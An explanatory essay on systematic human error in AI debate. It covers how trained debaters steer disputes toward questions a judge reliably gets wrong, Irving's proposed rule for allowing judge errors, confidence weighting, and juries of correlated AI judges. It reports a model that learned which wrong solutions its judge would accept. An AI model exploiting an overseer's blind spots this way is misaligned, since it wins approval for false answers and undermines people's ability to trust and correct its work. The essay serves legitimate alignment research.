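Geoffrey Irving examined systematic human error in a 2025 post for the British government's AI Security Institute. He notes that both the institute's safety case sketch for debate and Anthropic's research agenda identify it as a weak point.

Random errors are fairly easy to deal with. If a tired judge gives the wrong answer one time in five, developers can ask the same question on several days and take the most common answer. A judge's systematic errors are predictable, so asking again produces the same wrong answer.

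A developer might hope that such errors are rare. Let *H*(*x*) be the human judge's answer to question *x*, and let *μ* describe how often each question comes up. The hope is that, for some small number *ε*:

Pr(*H*(*x*) is wrong) ≤ *ε*, when *x* is drawn from *μ*

Irving points out that this statement means little until somebody specifies *μ*. It could describe the questions people normally face, or the questions judges end up answering once training has made the debaters good at winning. The two sets may be very different, so a judge who is reliable on the first may be unreliable on the second.

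When asked what a DNA match proves, people often mistake a 1% chance of a random match for a 99% chance of guilt. Suppose a judge gets 80% of such questions wrong and every other question right. Suppose also that they ordinarily make up 2.5% of the questions the judge faces, but that trained debaters steer half of their disputes towards these questions.

| | Ordinary questions | Questions that debaters choose |
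|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| About what a match proves | 250 | 5,000 |
| Judge's errors | 200 | 4,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 40% |

The judge's accuracy on each kind of question is the same in both columns. The error rate is 20 times higher only because the difficult kind comes up 20 times as often. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works for any judge whose mistakes cluster in a small group of questions.

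Training makes a debater more likely to repeat whatever has won before, so it will drift towards the questions its judge gets wrong, even without a theory of human psychology. This happened in the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, where a model with no critic learned which wrong solutions its judge would accept.

An honest debater would try to steer the dispute away from points that the judge reliably gets wrong. That may work if the false claim has several weak points and the judge understands at least one of them. It fails if the claim depends entirely on a point the judge gets wrong. The rules also matter, since one debater may decide how to break up a claim while the other decides which part to challenge.

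Human advocates steer too, by choosing which issues to contest and which experts to call. But a trial lawyer gets one verdict per case, usually without an explanation, and may see only a few dozen in a career. An AI debater can learn from many thousands of verdicts by the same judge. Error rates measured in court therefore reflect much weaker steering than an AI debate might involve. Spencer's estimate that juries are right about five times in six, even if exact, applies only to disputes brought by human lawyers, and the same jurors could do far worse on questions chosen by trained debaters.

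Court error rates are not a good measure of how well jurors judge ordinary questions either. Parties often settle clear cases before trial, so the cases juries see are probably harder than average. Jurors could therefore err more often in court than on everyday questions, but still much less often than they would in AI debates.

### Allowing for errors in the rules

Unlike anyone trying to measure error in court, developers can record the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge and test the judge on a sample of them. The difficulty is finding the right answers. When a reader of Irving's post asked how anyone could measure *ε* without them, one reply was that a team of experts with plenty of time can sometimes give more accurate answers than the usual judge. This would work for the DNA questions, which any statistician could mark, but not for questions beyond every human expert.

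Another suggestion was to allow for as much error as possible without making debate useless. Developers would raise *ε* until the debates stopped producing progress on the task, then lower it slightly. This method sets *ε* by what keeps debate useful, not by what is safe. Its proposer conceded in the same reply that it "isn't amazing".

Irving's own proposal changes the rules so that a debater can win only with an argument that survives some errors by the judge. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob first chooses a rule that marks up to a share *ε* of all questions as unreliable. If the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds up even if the judge is wrong on that share of questions. Irving is less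 sure what happens when their ability is limited.

The choice of *μ* also causes problems here. If the limit is 2% of ordinary questions, an honest Bob can mark all 200 that the judge gets wrong in the example, but a dishonest Bob can instead mark 200 questions that an honest Alice needs. One commenter worried that the questions relevant to a dispute will usually be a tiny share of all questions, so Bob could mark them all and Alice could prove nothing. If the limit is instead 2% of the questions that debaters choose, Bob can mark only 200 of the 4,000 that the judge gets wrong.

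Bob's rule would also be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy whether to reject each question, much as Barnes and Christiano used saved copies to stop debaters from changing their story. Developers could test the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. But the copy would need to have worked out most of its objections before the debate, and Irving does not yet know how to avoid this requirement.

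### Better use of human judges

Other remedies try to reduce the errors themselves, though researchers know little about where these errors lie. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that the human judgements used to train AI have received strikingly little study. They list biased judgement and the difficulty of checking work outside one's expertise among the main bottlenecks. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* proposes testing whether judges do better with more time, discussion, help from weaker AI systems or a chance to question the stronger system. It also warns that judges may ignore an AI assistant or follow it uncritically.

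One of its proposals is to give more weight to confident judges. Carro and colleagues found some support for this among people who read their AI debates. Across two of their experiments, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only about a quarter of verdicts met that threshold, so a developer who used only those would have to hold about four times as many debates. Confidence may also be a poor guide to systematic errors. People who misread a DNA match usually feel sure of their reasoning, and debaters trained against confidence-weighted verdicts would have an incentive to make judges confident as well as wrong.

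### Juries of debate judges

Courts use juries to guard against one person's errors, and AI debate could do the same. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) proposes "debate-by-jury" as a partial remedy for systematic errors. A jury helps when jurors' errors are mostly unrelated, but one whose members share a bias can do worse than a single judge.

In the DNA example, suppose 11 jurors vote and only two misunderstand what a match proves. The other nine outvote them every time, so the debaters gain nothing by steering towards those questions. Now suppose all 11 are as confused as the original judge, so that each has an 80% chance of getting such a question wrong. The majority will then be wrong about 99% of the time, because voting removes occasional correct answers just as it removes random mistakes. If half the questions are of this kind, the jury's overall error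 rate is about 49%, compared with 40% for one judge.

AI judges share many of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated. The study summarises this with an effective number of judges. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, the effective number is:

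*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.391, the nine judges provided roughly as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Adding more would hardly help, since a panel of 100 with the same correlation would provide only about as much information as 2.5 independent judges.

*SLMJury* (2026) found a similar limit with small language models that judged whether answers were correct. The best single model was right 89.55% of the time. The best three-model jury drawn from the top five reached 89.61%, at three times the cost.

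In experiments by Carro and colleagues, votes by small groups of people were more accurate than individual verdicts, but panels of AI judges gained little from voting. The researchers instructed some AI judges to start with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not reliably change its accuracy. When most judges on a panel of identical models started with the same false belief, voting usually preserved it.

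Discussion improved the accuracy of mixed panels but not of identical ones. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% after discussion, a drop small enough to be chance. In panels that combined different models, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Outvoted judges in the identical panels gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, while the reverse was true in the mixed panels. The mixed panels also gave judges different invented backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or the backgrounds explains the difference.

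These studies do not show how strongly human jurors' errors are correlated, but the mock trials suggest that some mistakes are common to most jurors. Jurors drawn at random from the community have different experiences, but most will have the same trouble with probabilities and confounds. Adding specialists would help with those mistakes, although specialists can share errors of their own, as arson investigators did for decades. Developers who wanted to rely on a jury would therefore have to measure how often its members make the same mistake on the questions that trained debaters choose, and repeat the test as the debaters adapt to the jury.
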